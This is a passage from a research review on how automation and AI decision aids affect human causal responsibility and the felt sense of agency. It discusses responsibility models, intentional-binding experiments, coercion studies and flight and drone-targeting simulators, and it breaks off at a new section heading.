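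At a dairy in Israel, a control-room operator presses a button to flush a milk container with detergent when a sensor indicates that the container is empty. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and indicates that a full container is empty. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, calculated that an alert is right 99.975% of the time. The operators estimated that their own memory of which containers are full is right about 90% of the time.

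Flushing a full container costs 5,040 shekels on average. The operator can instead climb a ladder and look inside first, but if the alert was right and the container is empty, the delay to production costs 750 shekels. Even when he suspects a false alert, the chance that the container is empty is 99.775%, so the expected cost of flushing is 0.00225 × 5,040, or about 11 shekels, and the expected cost of checking is 0.99775 × 750, or about 748. His best policy is therefore to flush every time. If he follows it, the sensor completely determines the action and his causal responsibility is zero, even though he has two actions to choose from and presses the button himself.

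The operator's calculated responsibility of zero depends on which actions the calculation includes. Douer and colleagues also showed staff a scenario in which the shift supervisor had filled the container half an hour before the false alert. The dairy's real supervisor, who held the operator fully responsible for the loss, pointed out that the operator could have called to ask. The calculation doesn't include that option. If a call takes less than 11 shekels' worth of working time, it is worth making whenever the operator has doubts. An operator who called would no longer depend entirely on the sensor, so his responsibility would rise above zero.

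### Can people tell how much they contribute?

Two laboratory experiments suggest that people can judge their influence quite well, although the tenth round of the drone experiment suggests that they judge it badly. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) had students inspect items from an imaginary factory, 40% of which were defective. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Defective items tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped, so students could not be certain which items were defective. A red or green light showed how an automated system had classified the item. Students earned a point for each correct decision, and lost one for rejecting a good item and two for accepting a defective one.

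In the first experiment, 60 students each worked with a weak system, which classified 69% of items correctly, and a strong one, which classified 87% correctly. Douer and Meyer also made the task harder for half the students by increasing the overlap in heights. In the second experiment, 30 other students did the harder version with two strong systems. One was overcautious and missed almost no defective items, but showed a red light for 65% of the good ones.

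The table gives three figures for each combination. The calculated share is what the model predicts for a perfectly rational person, and the measured share comes from what the students did. The students' rating is the average of their answers to three questions, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student's task | System | Calculated share | Measured share | Own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
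| Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Strong | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Strong but overcautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six rows, the measured share correlates at 0.98 with the calculated share and at 0.94 with the students' own ratings. Both correlations use six averages, so they don't show that each student judged her own contribution well.

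The largest errors occurred when students with the hard task used a strong system. They should have contributed 12% but contributed 46% and 43%, because they overestimated their own ability. In the first experiment, this extra influence made the students and the system together worse at telling good items from defective ones than the system was alone, so the students would have done better to copy the light. The calculated 12% was the right amount of influence, and a designer who tried to increase it would have made the inspections less accurate.

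Douer and Meyer also found that the students' ratings depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had actually contributed. In the first experiment, the perceived quality of the system accounted for nearly twice as much of the effect on their ratings as their measured contribution did (0.21 against 0.12), and in the second more than three times as much (1.58 against 0.46). Students seem to have reasoned that a good system had left them little to do. That inference was reasonable here because they could see how good each system was, but it could mislead someone working with a system that only looks impressive.

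These students may have judged their influence better than the drone operators did because they worked through 100 items with each system and learned after every decision whether they had been right. The drone operators rated a single crash and never found out what the other buttons would have done.

The questions also differed. The students' ratings were based on three statements, none of which mentioned responsibility. One was "I used the indications from the classification system to select an action", which Douer and Meyer scored in reverse. Students also rated a separate statement that a human aided by the system "remains responsible for the classification process". Those with the hard task and the strong system gave it 4.3 on average, compared with 2.5 for their own contribution. Douer and Meyer caution against comparing the two scales directly, and after rescaling they found the same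 pattern in both. Still, people may well recognise that they contributed little and also believe that the person in charge remains responsible.

### Why a causal share does not settle blame

Douer and Meyer treat a causal contribution as a condition for blame, not as a measure of how much blame someone deserves. But their formula doesn't test even that condition well. An overseer of the weapon system might neglect her job and approve every target without looking at the footage. Her actions could then be predicted perfectly from the system's output, so her measured share of causal responsibility would be zero. If low causal responsibility excused people, overseers could avoid blame by paying less attention.

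Comparing a person's measured share with the share calculated for an ideal operator helps show whether they did less than they could have. If a careful overseer with the same footage would have contributed 50%, this overseer fell far short. The dairy operator who flushes a container did not fall short, because in the model an ideal operator would also have contributed nothing. But a gap between the two shares doesn't prove fault. The students who contributed 46% instead of 12% had made an honest mistake about their own ability.

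An operator can have a high share and also a good excuse, for example if she overrules the software because of an altitude reading that she could not have known was false. The method in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) scores how blameworthy an action is relative to an alternative, using probabilities that depend on what each party knows.

In the tenth round of the drone experiment, an approach like this would excuse a participant who pressed the button that looked safest. It could still fault someone who pressed an obviously dangerous one without thinking, because she took a risk she should have recognised, even though the drone would have crashed anyway.

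Douer and Meyer's responsibility shares are also averages over many events, and they say that the measures do not apply to a single past event. In the factory example, an operator who departs from the alarm once in a hundred times has a causal responsibility of 8%. If on that one occasion she leaves the machine running despite a correct alarm and it catches fire, it would be absurd to hold her only 8% responsible for the fire.

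## Button-press experiments: from one key to seven

People's reports of their own control can be self-serving, so many psychologists instead measure the sense of agency through intentional binding. If an action and its effect seem closer together in time when people feel more in control, researchers can track that feeling without asking about it.

The experiments are much simpler than the drone task. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and judges when the press or the tone happened, or how much time passed between them. Usually no key is better than any other, so researchers can change the number of available actions without making the task easier or harder to get right.

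### How researchers measure binding

The original method uses a clock face on a screen, with a hand that completes a turn about every two and a half seconds. Psychologists call it the Libet clock, after the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet. The participant presses a key when she likes, then reports where the hand was when she pressed the key or heard the tone.

People make small errors even when they judge a single event, so researchers measure those errors separately. In baseline trials, the participant presses a key and hears nothing, or hears a tone without pressing anything. In operant trials, her key press causes the tone. The difference between her average errors in the two kinds of trial is the shift. Antusch, Aarts and Custers (2019), in *The Role of Intentional Strength in Shaping the Sense of Agency*, followed this procedure with 36 people and a tone that came 250 milliseconds (ms)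 after the press:

| Event | Judged on its own | Judged when the press caused the tone | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key press | 5 ms early | 40 ms late | 45 ms towards the tone |
| Tone | 19 ms late | 34 ms early | 53 ms towards the press |

The two shifts add up to 98 ms of binding. The gap between the judged times of the press and the tone was about 176 ms, compared with about 274 ms if participants had judged both as they did in the baseline trials.

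In a later method, participants estimate how many milliseconds passed between the press and the tone, and a shorter estimate counts as stronger binding. *Social Agency as a continuum* (Silver, Tatler and colleagues, 2020) notes that researchers can use the clock to tell whether the perceived time of the press or of the tone shifted, but participants have to watch it constantly and can attend to little else. Estimating the interval leaves their eyes free, but many of these studies only compare estimates between two versions of a task, so "stronger binding" can mean that people overestimated the interval by less in one version than in the other.

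### Seven keys, one tone

Barlas and Obhi (2013), in *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency*, gave participants a pad with seven buttons. In some blocks they could press only one particular button, in others any of three, and in others any of the seven. The same tone followed 200 ms later, whichever button they pressed. The researchers used the Libet clock and analysed the judgments of 23 people. The figures below, in milliseconds, come from the average errors they report. A negative error means the judgment was too early, and a negative shift in the tone means its judged time moved towards the press.

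| Keys | Press with no tone | Press followed by tone | Shift in the press | Shift in the tone | Overall binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | −36 | −13 | +23 | +11 | 12 |
| Three | −19 | −13 | +6 | −24 | 30 |
| Seven | −58 | −11 | +47 | −20 | 67 |

Overall binding was strongest with seven keys and weakest with one, and only the difference between those two conditions was significant. That result depends on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction and so has a lower threshold for significance. The test statistic was 2.00. With 23 people, the threshold is about 1.72 for a one-tailed test and about 2.07 for the more usual two-tailed test.

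The averages also raise doubts about what the extra keys changed. When a tone followed, people's estimates of when they pressed were nearly the same however many keys they had. The estimates differed in the silent trials, where they were 58 ms too early with seven keys and 19 ms too early with three. The silent trials account for all the extra binding with seven keys compared with three, and about two-fifths of the extra compared with one.

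The number of keys affected the silent baseline trials but hardly affected presses with a tone. This casts some doubt on Barlas and Obhi's argument that subtracting the baseline removes any effect of the mental effort of choosing because people make the same effort in both kinds of trial. Perhaps choosing among seven keys makes people sense the press earlier, and the tone then cancels the effect. The pattern could also be noise, since 23 people were reading times off a clock with only 12 marks, about 208 ms apart.

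If the effect is real, binding can increase even when people gain no influence over the outcome. Every key produced the same tone, so participants with seven keys had no more control over what they heard than participants with one.

### Adding a question about control

Barlas and Kopp (2018), in *Action Choice and Outcome Congruency Independently Affect Intentional Binding*, measured binding in 22 people and also asked how much control they felt, which Barlas and Obhi had not done. The pad had keys for left, right, up and down, and on each trial the screen showed which of them participants could press, from one key to all four. After the press, an arrow appeared with a beep. Half the time, at random, the arrow pointed in the direction of the pressed key, and otherwise it pointed in one of the other three directions. In one part of the experiment, participants estimated the delay between the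 press and the arrow. In another, they rated their control over what had appeared, from 1 to 6.

| Condition | Average estimate of the delay | Average control rating |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 432 ms | 3.32 |
| Two keys | 419 ms | 3.50 |
| Three keys | 413 ms | 3.70 |
| Four keys | 407 ms | 3.87 |
| Arrow matched the key | 413 ms | 4.40 |
| Arrow did not match | 421 ms | 2.80 |

Both measures changed in the expected direction as the number of keys grew. The rise in the ratings fits Weller and colleagues' (2020) observation that most studies find stronger judgments of agency when people can freely select among several actions. Each extra key added about 0.2 points, with no sign of the jump at the second option that appeared in the drone experiment. The designs may explain this difference, since Barlas and Kopp's participants went through all four versions in random order and could compare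 them from one moment to the next, whereas each drone operator saw only one menu.

Participants' ratings of how much control they felt depended much more on whether the arrow matched the key than on how many keys they had. A match raised the average rating by 1.60 points, nearly three times as much as going from one key to four (0.55), even though participants could not influence whether the arrow would match.

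The number of keys affected the time estimates more than a match did, the reverse of the pattern in the ratings. Going from one key to four shortened the estimates by 25 ms, while a match shortened them by only 8 ms. The ratings all came from trials with a delay of 100 ms. At that delay the number of keys had no effect on the time estimates; the effect appeared only at 300 and 500 ms. If binding and ratings measured the same feeling, the same factors should have affected both under the same conditions.

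Participants also had no reason to prefer one key over another, and they took about half a second to press whether they had one key or four. A drone operator chooses an action because she thinks it will work, and button-press experiments cannot show how having such a reason affects her sense of agency.

### Choosing and obeying

An order can take away a person's choice without reducing the number of keys in front of her. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) tested pairs of female students who took turns as "agent" and "victim". One key earned the agent five pence per press and took money from the victim or, in another group, gave her a painful electric shock. The other key did no harm and earned nothing. Either key caused a tone after 200, 500 or 800 ms, and the agent estimated the delay. In the free-choice condition, she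 chose which key to press while the experimenter looked away. In the coercive condition, the experimenter stood next to her and gave an order before every press.

The average estimate was 370 ms when agents chose freely and 437 ms when they obeyed. A second experiment with 20 people, all using shocks, gave 366 and 425 ms. The researchers found no sign that the effect depended on whether the press did harm. Estimates under orders were similar to those in a control condition where the experimenter pushed the agent's finger down on the key. Caspar and colleagues conclude that people who obey orders may experience their actions as closer to passive movements.

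The agents' own answers only partly support this conclusion. Participants in the second experiment rated how responsible they felt on a scale from 0 to 100%, averaging 87% for free choices, 35% for orders and 18% for presses in which the experimenter moved their finger. Obeying clearly reduced felt responsibility, but people still felt about twice as responsible for a press they made under orders as for one the experimenter forced, a difference that did not appear in the time estimates.

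Caspar and colleagues also recorded the brain's early electrical response to the tone, which was about a quarter smaller under orders. They take this as a sign that coerced people process the results of their actions less fully. Other researchers have treated a smaller response as a sign that people caused the tone themselves, because the brain tends to damp down sensations it can predict from its own movements. Caspar and colleagues reply that this damping occurs only very soon after an action, and their tones came too late for it. Even so, the recording does not establish what participants experienced.

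Boredom or practice could have affected the 2016 comparison, because free choice always came before orders. So could the order itself, which adds an extra event just before the press. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders*, again found longer estimates under orders and argue that the extra event cannot explain them. They also tested the people who gave the orders. Commanders' estimates were no shorter when they gave orders than when the agents chose for themselves, so commanders did not seem to gain the agency that agents seemed to lose. Similarly, participants in the drone experiment with a single action felt less responsible but did not hold the AI much more responsible.

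In *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time*, Akyüz, Marien and colleagues (2024) moved the financial version online and analysed data from 42 people. The victim was a confederate of the researchers and never had a turn as agent, which ruled out revenge. A recorded voice gave the orders, and half the participants did the forced trials before the free-choice trials. During forced trials, only the ordered key worked.

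The average estimate was 348 ms for free choices and 370 ms for forced ones. The difference was significant, but only about a third as large as in the original experiment. Participants may have felt less pressure without an experimenter standing over them, but this is a guess because the studies differed in many ways. Akyüz and colleagues also did not check whether participants believed they were taking money from a real person.

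Perceived autonomy differed much more, averaging 6.00 for free choices and 2.50 for forced ones on a scale from 1 to 9. Free choices averaged 7.04 among people who made them first, but 4.85 among people who had already completed 60 forced trials. An operator who has worked with a restrictive interface may therefore not feel fully autonomous as soon as the restrictions are removed. The order of the blocks had no detectable effect on the time estimates, so a researcher who measured only binding would miss the change in perceived autonomy.

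Experience of following orders may also matter. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, found that orders affected the time estimates of junior cadets and civilian students differently. Results from students may therefore not apply well to people whose jobs have trained them to follow instructions.

A weaker feeling of agency doesn't excuse what someone did. Caspar and colleagues say that their results do not legitimise the defence of "only obeying orders", because society can still expect people to resist. An order leaves a person more choice than a disabled button does, because they can usually still refuse and accept the consequences.

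### Does binding measure agency at all?

If binding measures the sense of agency, people with stronger binding should tend to report feeling more agency. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency*, tested this with 78 people. Participants pressed a key that caused a tone after 200, 400 or 1,200 ms, then held down the space bar for as long as the gap had seemed to last. As a baseline, they did the same for gaps between two tones played by the computer. Between blocks, they rated how confident they were that their key presses had produced the tones.

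The experiment clearly reproduced the binding effect, but the strength of binding was not significantly correlated with the agency ratings, with correlations ranging from 0.08 to 0.21. Unreliable measurement of binding probably does not fully explain this, because each person's binding at one delay correlated with their binding at the other delays at 0.41 to 0.72. The study was large enough to detect correlations of about 0.3, so a weak link remains possible. Dewey and Knoblich add that the link might be stronger when people have real doubts about what they caused, since the answer was fairly obvious in their task.

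Vogel, Jording and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression*, found no correlation either, in 39 patients with depression and 42 other people. But their questionnaire asked about people's general sense of agency, which may not match what someone feels during a particular key press. Other studies have found positive correlations. Silver and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, with some studies reporting a correlation, some a weak one and some none.

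Critics argue that binding comes instead from believing that one event caused another. People expect causes and effects to be close together in time, so when they are unsure how long a gap lasted, they judge it shorter if they think one event caused the other. This would explain why binding can occur without agency. Dewey and Knoblich describe an earlier experiment in which one person started a movement and a second person's hand was passively carried along. Both showed binding, but only the person who started the movement reported a sense of agency. Vogel and colleagues also think binding is more likely to reflect causation.

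But belief in a causal link does not easily explain the experiments on choice. Barlas and Obhi's participants had as much reason to believe they had caused the tone with one key as with seven, and Caspar and colleagues' tones followed the press just as reliably when participants were under orders. If those effects are real, something else must have changed. It could be the sense of agency, but it could also be attention, since people may follow the result of an action more closely when they chose it than when they were told to do it.

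Recent experiments on learning make attention, or something close to it, look more plausible. Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard (2025), in *Intentional binding decreases during learning*, had people play a farming game in which they had to discover the best moment to harvest a crop. Each press won or lost a penny depending on its timing. It also caused a tone, and players estimated the delay between press and tone before finding out whether they had won. As they settled into a steady rhythm and stopped adjusting their timing, binding weakened.

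The decline appeared when the game was lenient, so that players often won even if their timing was some way off, but not when it was strict. It also disappeared when the tone arrived with the result, which gave players a reason to keep attending to the tone. Seghezzi and colleagues suggest that the sense of agency itself may fade as an action becomes routine. However, they acknowledge that better performance generally goes with stronger reported control, and they did not collect such reports. The results fit equally well with the idea that binding depends on how closely people monitor what follows their actions.

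Defenders of the measure no longer claim that binding is unique to agency. Seghezzi and colleagues accept that any two associated events may seem closer together, but argue that a voluntary action can strengthen this effect. They cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Tanaka and colleagues, which found that intentional action contributes to binding alongside other causes such as predictability. They also note that a 2019 experiment by Suzuki and colleagues, often used against the measure, failed to replicate in a later attempt. They conclude that binding has "some value as a proxy measure" and that researchers should ask whether the factor each experiment varied is a plausible part of agency.

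The experiment by Antusch and colleagues gives this defence some support. One key earned money 80% of the time and the other 20%, but both caused the same tone, which carried no information about the reward. People perceived the tone as coming 8 ms earlier after pressing the better key. Because both keys had the same causal link to the tone, the researchers attribute the difference to a stronger intention to act. But a key that usually earns money may simply hold people's attention better.

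Binding does not always appear when people move voluntarily. In a virtual-reality experiment, *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026), passive movements produced more time compression than active ones at delays of 400 and 600 ms. The paper's inference that participants had no implicit sense of agency depends on binding being a valid measure, and the result could just as well be a reason to doubt that it is.

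*Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026), a study of joint action, reports that binding reflected the sense of agency when two humans moved together but not when a human moved with a computer. If that holds more widely, binding may be least informative about human-computer partnerships, where designers would like to use it. Researchers have already used it to study pilots who share control with an autopilot.

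## Flight and battlefield simulators: automation that takes over steps

An autopilot usually takes over whole parts of a pilot's job, such as working out a new heading or entering it into the aircraft's controls, rather than removing options one at a time. When Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues published *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), they knew of no earlier study of the sense of agency in such a setting. They tested 13 people from the French aerospace lab ONERA, none with particular expertise in flying.

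Participants watched a simulated aircraft follow a planned route on a navigation display. When another plane appeared in its path, a red circle marked the conflict. Avoiding it took three steps: choosing a new heading, entering it with a scroll wheel, and pressing a button to engage it. A green light and a short sound confirmed the command. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms, a message announced whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict, and participants estimated the delay on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. The system always detected the conflict itself, but the four autopilot settings divided the other steps differently:

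| Autopilot setting | Chooses the heading | Enters it | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | Autopilot | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and entry | Autopilot | Autopilot | Person |
| Full automation | Autopilot | Autopilot | Autopilot |

Participants completed nine trials with each setting, and the order of the settings was random. After each set of nine, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt that they had caused the avoidance manoeuvre.

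The time estimates grew longer and the ratings fell with every step the autopilot took over. All the differences between settings were significant. The first three settings are the most informative because the interval always began with the same button press and only the earlier steps differed. Those steps must therefore have affected how people experienced what followed the press. Under full automation, participants pressed nothing and timed the delay from the green light, so the longer estimates there may partly reflect the different starting event.

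At the shortest delay, 750 ms, the autopilot setting had no significant effect on the estimates. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a window of time that depends on the task. This explanation is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

They also calculated each person's correlation between time estimates and ratings across the four settings. The average was −0.84, which they regard as support for using binding to measure agency. But any two quantities that change steadily across four settings will correlate strongly. The number of steps the person performed (three, two, one, none) would also correlate with the ratings, though it doesn't measure a feeling. Dewey and Knoblich tested whether people with stronger binding report more agency than other people, so their weak correlations don't contradict this one.

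The ratings themselves are less surprising, since a participant who watched the autopilot do everything and reported having caused little was right. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) warn in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* that people who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate each one differently, even when they feel equally in control in all of them.

### Losing a step and losing an option

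The review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* discusses the number of alternatives and the level of automation together, as two influences on how involved a person is in a task, but they can change independently. In the drone experiment, the software always detected the emergency and flew the selected manoeuvre. Cutting the menu from six actions to two gave the operator fewer options, but she still had to decide. Cutting it to one removed the decision step almost entirely, which put her in a position close to that of a flight simulator participant who only had to engage a heading that the autopilot had chosen and entered.

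The flight experiment also shows the effect of removing a step while leaving the participant's options unchanged. In the second and third settings, the autopilot picked the heading. Entering it with the scroll wheel gave participants no more say over the route than finding it already entered. By Douer and Meyer's measure, someone who always complied would have contributed nothing in either setting. Yet participants gave higher ratings when they turned the wheel themselves.

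A designer could therefore strengthen operators' sense of agency by giving them more manual tasks without giving them more influence. The effect would resemble that of a pseudo-choice, but with an extra task instead of an extra option.

### A steady decline or a safe level of help?

Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021), in *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, found a similar decline in a much simpler task. They tested 180 people online in three groups. The first group pressed a key whenever they liked, the second pressed it after an alert from the computer, and in the third the computer acted for them. A tone followed 1,250 to 2,250 ms later, and participants reproduced the delay by pressing the space bar twice. On average, the first group's reproductions were 29 ms too short, the second's 31 ms too long and the third's 84 ms too long. Each person experienced only one version,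 so participants could not have been spreading their answers across conditions.

Participants also had to remember either two or eight letters during each trial. This helps to test another explanation of the flight results, that people underestimated the delay because they had been busy choosing and entering a heading. Remembering more letters made the estimates longer in the group that received alerts and had no significant effect in the other groups. A companion paper, *Human-machine sense of agency* (Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes, 2021), used delays of 500 to 1,500 ms and found that binding weakened with more automation and with more mental work. Being busy therefore seems unlikely to explain the shorter estimates under manual control, although memorising letters is not the same as working on the task.

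Help does not always reduce the sense of agency, however. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, had 60 people use a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a moving bar. The computer reduced their errors by a fixed percentage:

displayed error = (1 − level of help) × actual error

If a participant's joystick would have put the cursor 100 pixels from the centre, it appeared 67 pixels away with 33% help, 10 with 90% help and 5 with 95% help. Under full automation, the cursor stayed at the centre whatever the participant did. Participants had to keep moving the joystick, because the cursor vanished if they stopped for more than a second. After each trial, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they had felt in control and how well they had performed.

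With 33% automation, people felt more in control than with none. At 66%, 80%, 85% and 90%, their ratings did not differ significantly from those under manual control. They felt less in control only at 95% and under full automation, even though they thought they performed best at those levels. Ueda and colleagues write in their abstract that the sense of agency grew with automation until it began to decline beyond 90%, but their data show a clear gain only at 33%.

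Ueda and colleagues did not tell participants about the help, so people may have felt in control because they took credit for the computer's work. That can't be the whole explanation, because Ueda and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura in which people felt more control with assistance even when they knew about it. Wen and colleagues argue that achieving an intended goal can sustain a sense of agency even when a movement doesn't turn out quite as expected. A small correction is also hard to notice, but the mismatch is much more obvious when the cursor barely leaves the centre however clumsily someone steers.

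This explanation also suggests that 90% is not a general limit. Ueda and colleagues expect people to tolerate more help with a vehicle like a tanker, which responds so slowly that its pilot can't easily tell what each command did. However, *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) reports that users' sense of agency fell as the robot's autonomy rose through five levels from 0 to 1. Most of the drop seemed to occur in the middle of the scale, where participants in the joystick experiment had reported no clear loss.

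The evidence therefore supports a steady decline in the sense of agency as a machine takes over more whole steps of a task. When a machine instead adjusts a movement that someone is already making, some help can preserve or even strengthen the sense of agency, but the amount of help that does so depends on the task. An operator who approves a finished proposal makes no continuous movement for the machine to improve, so the joystick results give little reason to expect her sense of agency to persist under 90% automation.

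### When the assistance makes mistakes

The reliability of the help also matters. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) tested a system that was less accurate than the participants, about as accurate, or more accurate. Participants watched a cloud of dots drift left or right among randomly moving dots and pressed an arrow key to avoid it. In half the trials they chose the direction, and in the other half they had to follow the system's choice. The system also displayed its confidence in each direction in half the trials. A sound followed each key press, and participants estimated the delay between the two.

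Among the 34 people in the analysis, binding was strongest with the least reliable system. They underestimated the delay by an average of 159 ms with that system and 127 ms with the most reliable one. The difference was significant only when the system displayed its confidence (184 against 121 ms). When the system did not display its confidence, binding was stronger if the system chose the direction (156 ms) than if the participant did (121 ms). The flight experiment and Caspar and colleagues' work on coercion would suggest the opposite.

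Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest that people put more effort into controlling a task when they can see that their assistant is unreliable, and that binding reflects this effort. This fits the suggestion from the farming game that binding depends on how closely people monitor the results of their actions. If so, stronger binding need not mean that people felt more in control. The experiment didn't measure whether they did, because the researchers left out ratings of agency for fear that these would influence what participants said about the system's acceptability.

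Participants' average rating of usefulness rose from 45 for the least reliable system to 67 for the most reliable. A designer who aimed only for strong binding would therefore choose the system that participants found least useful.

Displaying confidence may be a better way to support agency because it takes no step away from the person and adds no options. An earlier experiment by the same group, *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions*, linked more understandable assistance with a stronger sense of agency and better performance. Le Goff, Rey and colleagues, in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, tested a similar idea by telling operators what the system was about to do next. According to Vantrepotte and colleagues, this improved operators' sense of agency, performance and acceptance of the system.

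### Deciding whether to fire

In the flight and dot tasks, a mistake led to an error message at worst. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, put imaginary lives at stake. They recruited 31 cadets from Belgium's Royal Military Academy, all of whom had studied some of the law of armed conflict. The cadets played drone operators looking at a radar grid of 2,500 cells. A hundred grey cells each represented ten allied soldiers, and in two-thirds of the trials a white cell represented an enemy.

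If a cadet spared an enemy, five allies would die. If she attacked, the enemy would die, but any allies within five cells might die too. In the trials that the researchers called moral decisions, 10, 20 or 30 allies stood in this zone, with a 10% to 50% chance of being killed, depending on their distance. With 20 allies at 40% risk, attacking would kill eight of them on average, three more than holding fire. At 10% risk, it would kill two on average, three fewer than holding fire.

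The cadets worked with three levels of help. At the lowest level, they could display a blue boundary around the enemy to see which allies were in danger. The next level added a coloured scale showing the risk of an attack. At the highest level, the system replaced the scale with a recommendation to attack or not, based on which choice had the lower expected losses. The cadets didn't know how the system reached its recommendation. At every level, they had the same two actions, and made and confirmed the decision themselves.

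A tone followed the confirming key press after 200, 500 or 800 ms, and the cadets estimated the delay. After completing all the trials at one level, they rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 ("not responsible at all") to 100 ("entirely responsible").

| Help from the system | Choices with the lowest expected losses | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary only | 94.1% | 84 |
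| Boundary and risk scale | 92.6% | 72 |
| Boundary and recommendation | 95.8% | 59 |

The cadets felt significantly less responsible with either the risk scale or the recommendation than with the boundary alone. The difference between the scale and the recommendation was not quite significant. Even 59 is well above the midpoint of 0, so the cadets still considered themselves responsible.

Felt responsibility can evidently fall even when operators have no fewer actions available. The risk scale only supplied information and did not make the decision. The cadets may have felt that a decision was less their own when the system had done part of the analysis.

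The cadets' actual choices changed little. Salatino and colleagues write that assistance increased the number of choices with the lowest expected losses, but the only significant difference was between the recommendation and the risk scale. Neither differed significantly from the boundary alone. Assistance also had no significant effect on how often cadets attacked, but the attack rate was a poor test of its influence. Of the 15 combinations of risk and numbers in the moral trials, attacking had lower expected losses in seven, holding fire had lower expected losses in seven, and one was a tie. A cadet who followed every recommendation would therefore have attacked about half the time, close to the cadets' actual rate of 54%. Salatino and colleagues acknowledge that the expected losses may have been too easy to calculate.

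Binding did not change with the level of help, although the researchers had predicted from the flight experiment that it would. They had also expected moral decisions to strengthen binding, but it was weaker in the moral trials than in trials with no enemy or no risk to allies. The cadets took much longer over the moral decisions, and some may still have been thinking about them when the tone sounded.

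### Advice under time pressure

In a second experiment, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) tested 36 cadets and officers (*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*). The scenarios now included civilians and infrastructure as well as allies. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI recommendation that appeared after they had reviewed the details. They then saw the outcome and rated their responsibility for the decision on the same scale from −100 to 100.

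Average felt responsibility was 75 without AI and 69 with it. It was also slightly lower when participants had 4 seconds rather than 15 (71 against 73). Both differences were significant but small on a 200-point scale. The effect of AI was smaller than in the first experiment, possibly because participants saw the scenario before the advice and could start forming their own view.

The researchers had expected time pressure to make people rely more on the AI. They interpret the lower responsibility ratings as support for this, but people can feel less responsible for a rushed decision without having relied more on the AI. The only effect on attack rates they report is that of scenario type. Participants attacked in 60% of the moral trials, 96% of the trials where an attack was clearly justified, and 2% of the trials where it was clearly wrong.

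The group also cites its 2025 article in *Scientific Reports*, "Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility", as evidence that working with AI can diminish people's sense of responsibility. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026), written by three of the group's researchers, lists that article and both battlefield experiments under the heading "responsibility shift". The battlefield experiments cannot establish a shift, because participants rated only their own responsibility. They may simply have felt less of it, as the drone operators with a single action seem to have done.

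### How close the simulators come to real work

Unlike most button-press experiments, simulators give people a reason to prefer one action to another. They also divide a task into recognisable steps, so researchers can find out which steps matter to the person. A pilot or drone operator would recognise the problem on the screen, even if the simulator is much simpler than real equipment.

The participants are a bigger limitation. The cadets had military training, but the researchers did not select them for experience with drones, and the people in the flight experiment were not pilots. As with the drone experiment, the results may not carry over to professionals. Other studies have recruited more suitable participants. *Enhancing Pilot-Autopilot Collaboration in Cruising Operations Through Task Allocation* describes 24 cadet pilots flying an Airbus A320 simulator at three levels of automation,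 and Stroosma and Mulder (2025), in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, tested 20 airline pilots. But the first study concerned workload and vigilance and the second how quickly pilots notice faults, so neither shows whether the results hold for professionals.

None of the experiments on agency resembled a long shift. Participants in the flight simulator dealt with 36 conflicts in close succession, and the joystick sessions lasted about 20 minutes. Engineers worry about agency partly because an operator who has become disengaged from the task may be unable to take over when the automation fails. Ueda and colleagues cite the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as an example. Testing whether a weaker sense of agency contributes to this inability to take over would require hours of uneventful supervision followed by a failure, which none of these experiments included.

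The harm was imaginary too, since the allies were grey squares and the cadets knew that nobody would die. Caspar and colleagues' coercion experiments were more realistic in this respect, because pressing the wrong key gave another person a real electric shock.

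## Partial choice: narrowed menus and slightly adjustable forecasts

In the drone experiment, menus of two or four buttons preserved autonomy but brought no lasting gain in accuracy. A larger, later experiment showed that a shortened menu can greatly improve results if software picks the actions well. Older research on forecasting shows that people need only a little say before they accept a machine's advice, which also helps explain why designers might be tempted to offer a choice that has no effect.

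### Fighting a wildfire from a shortened list

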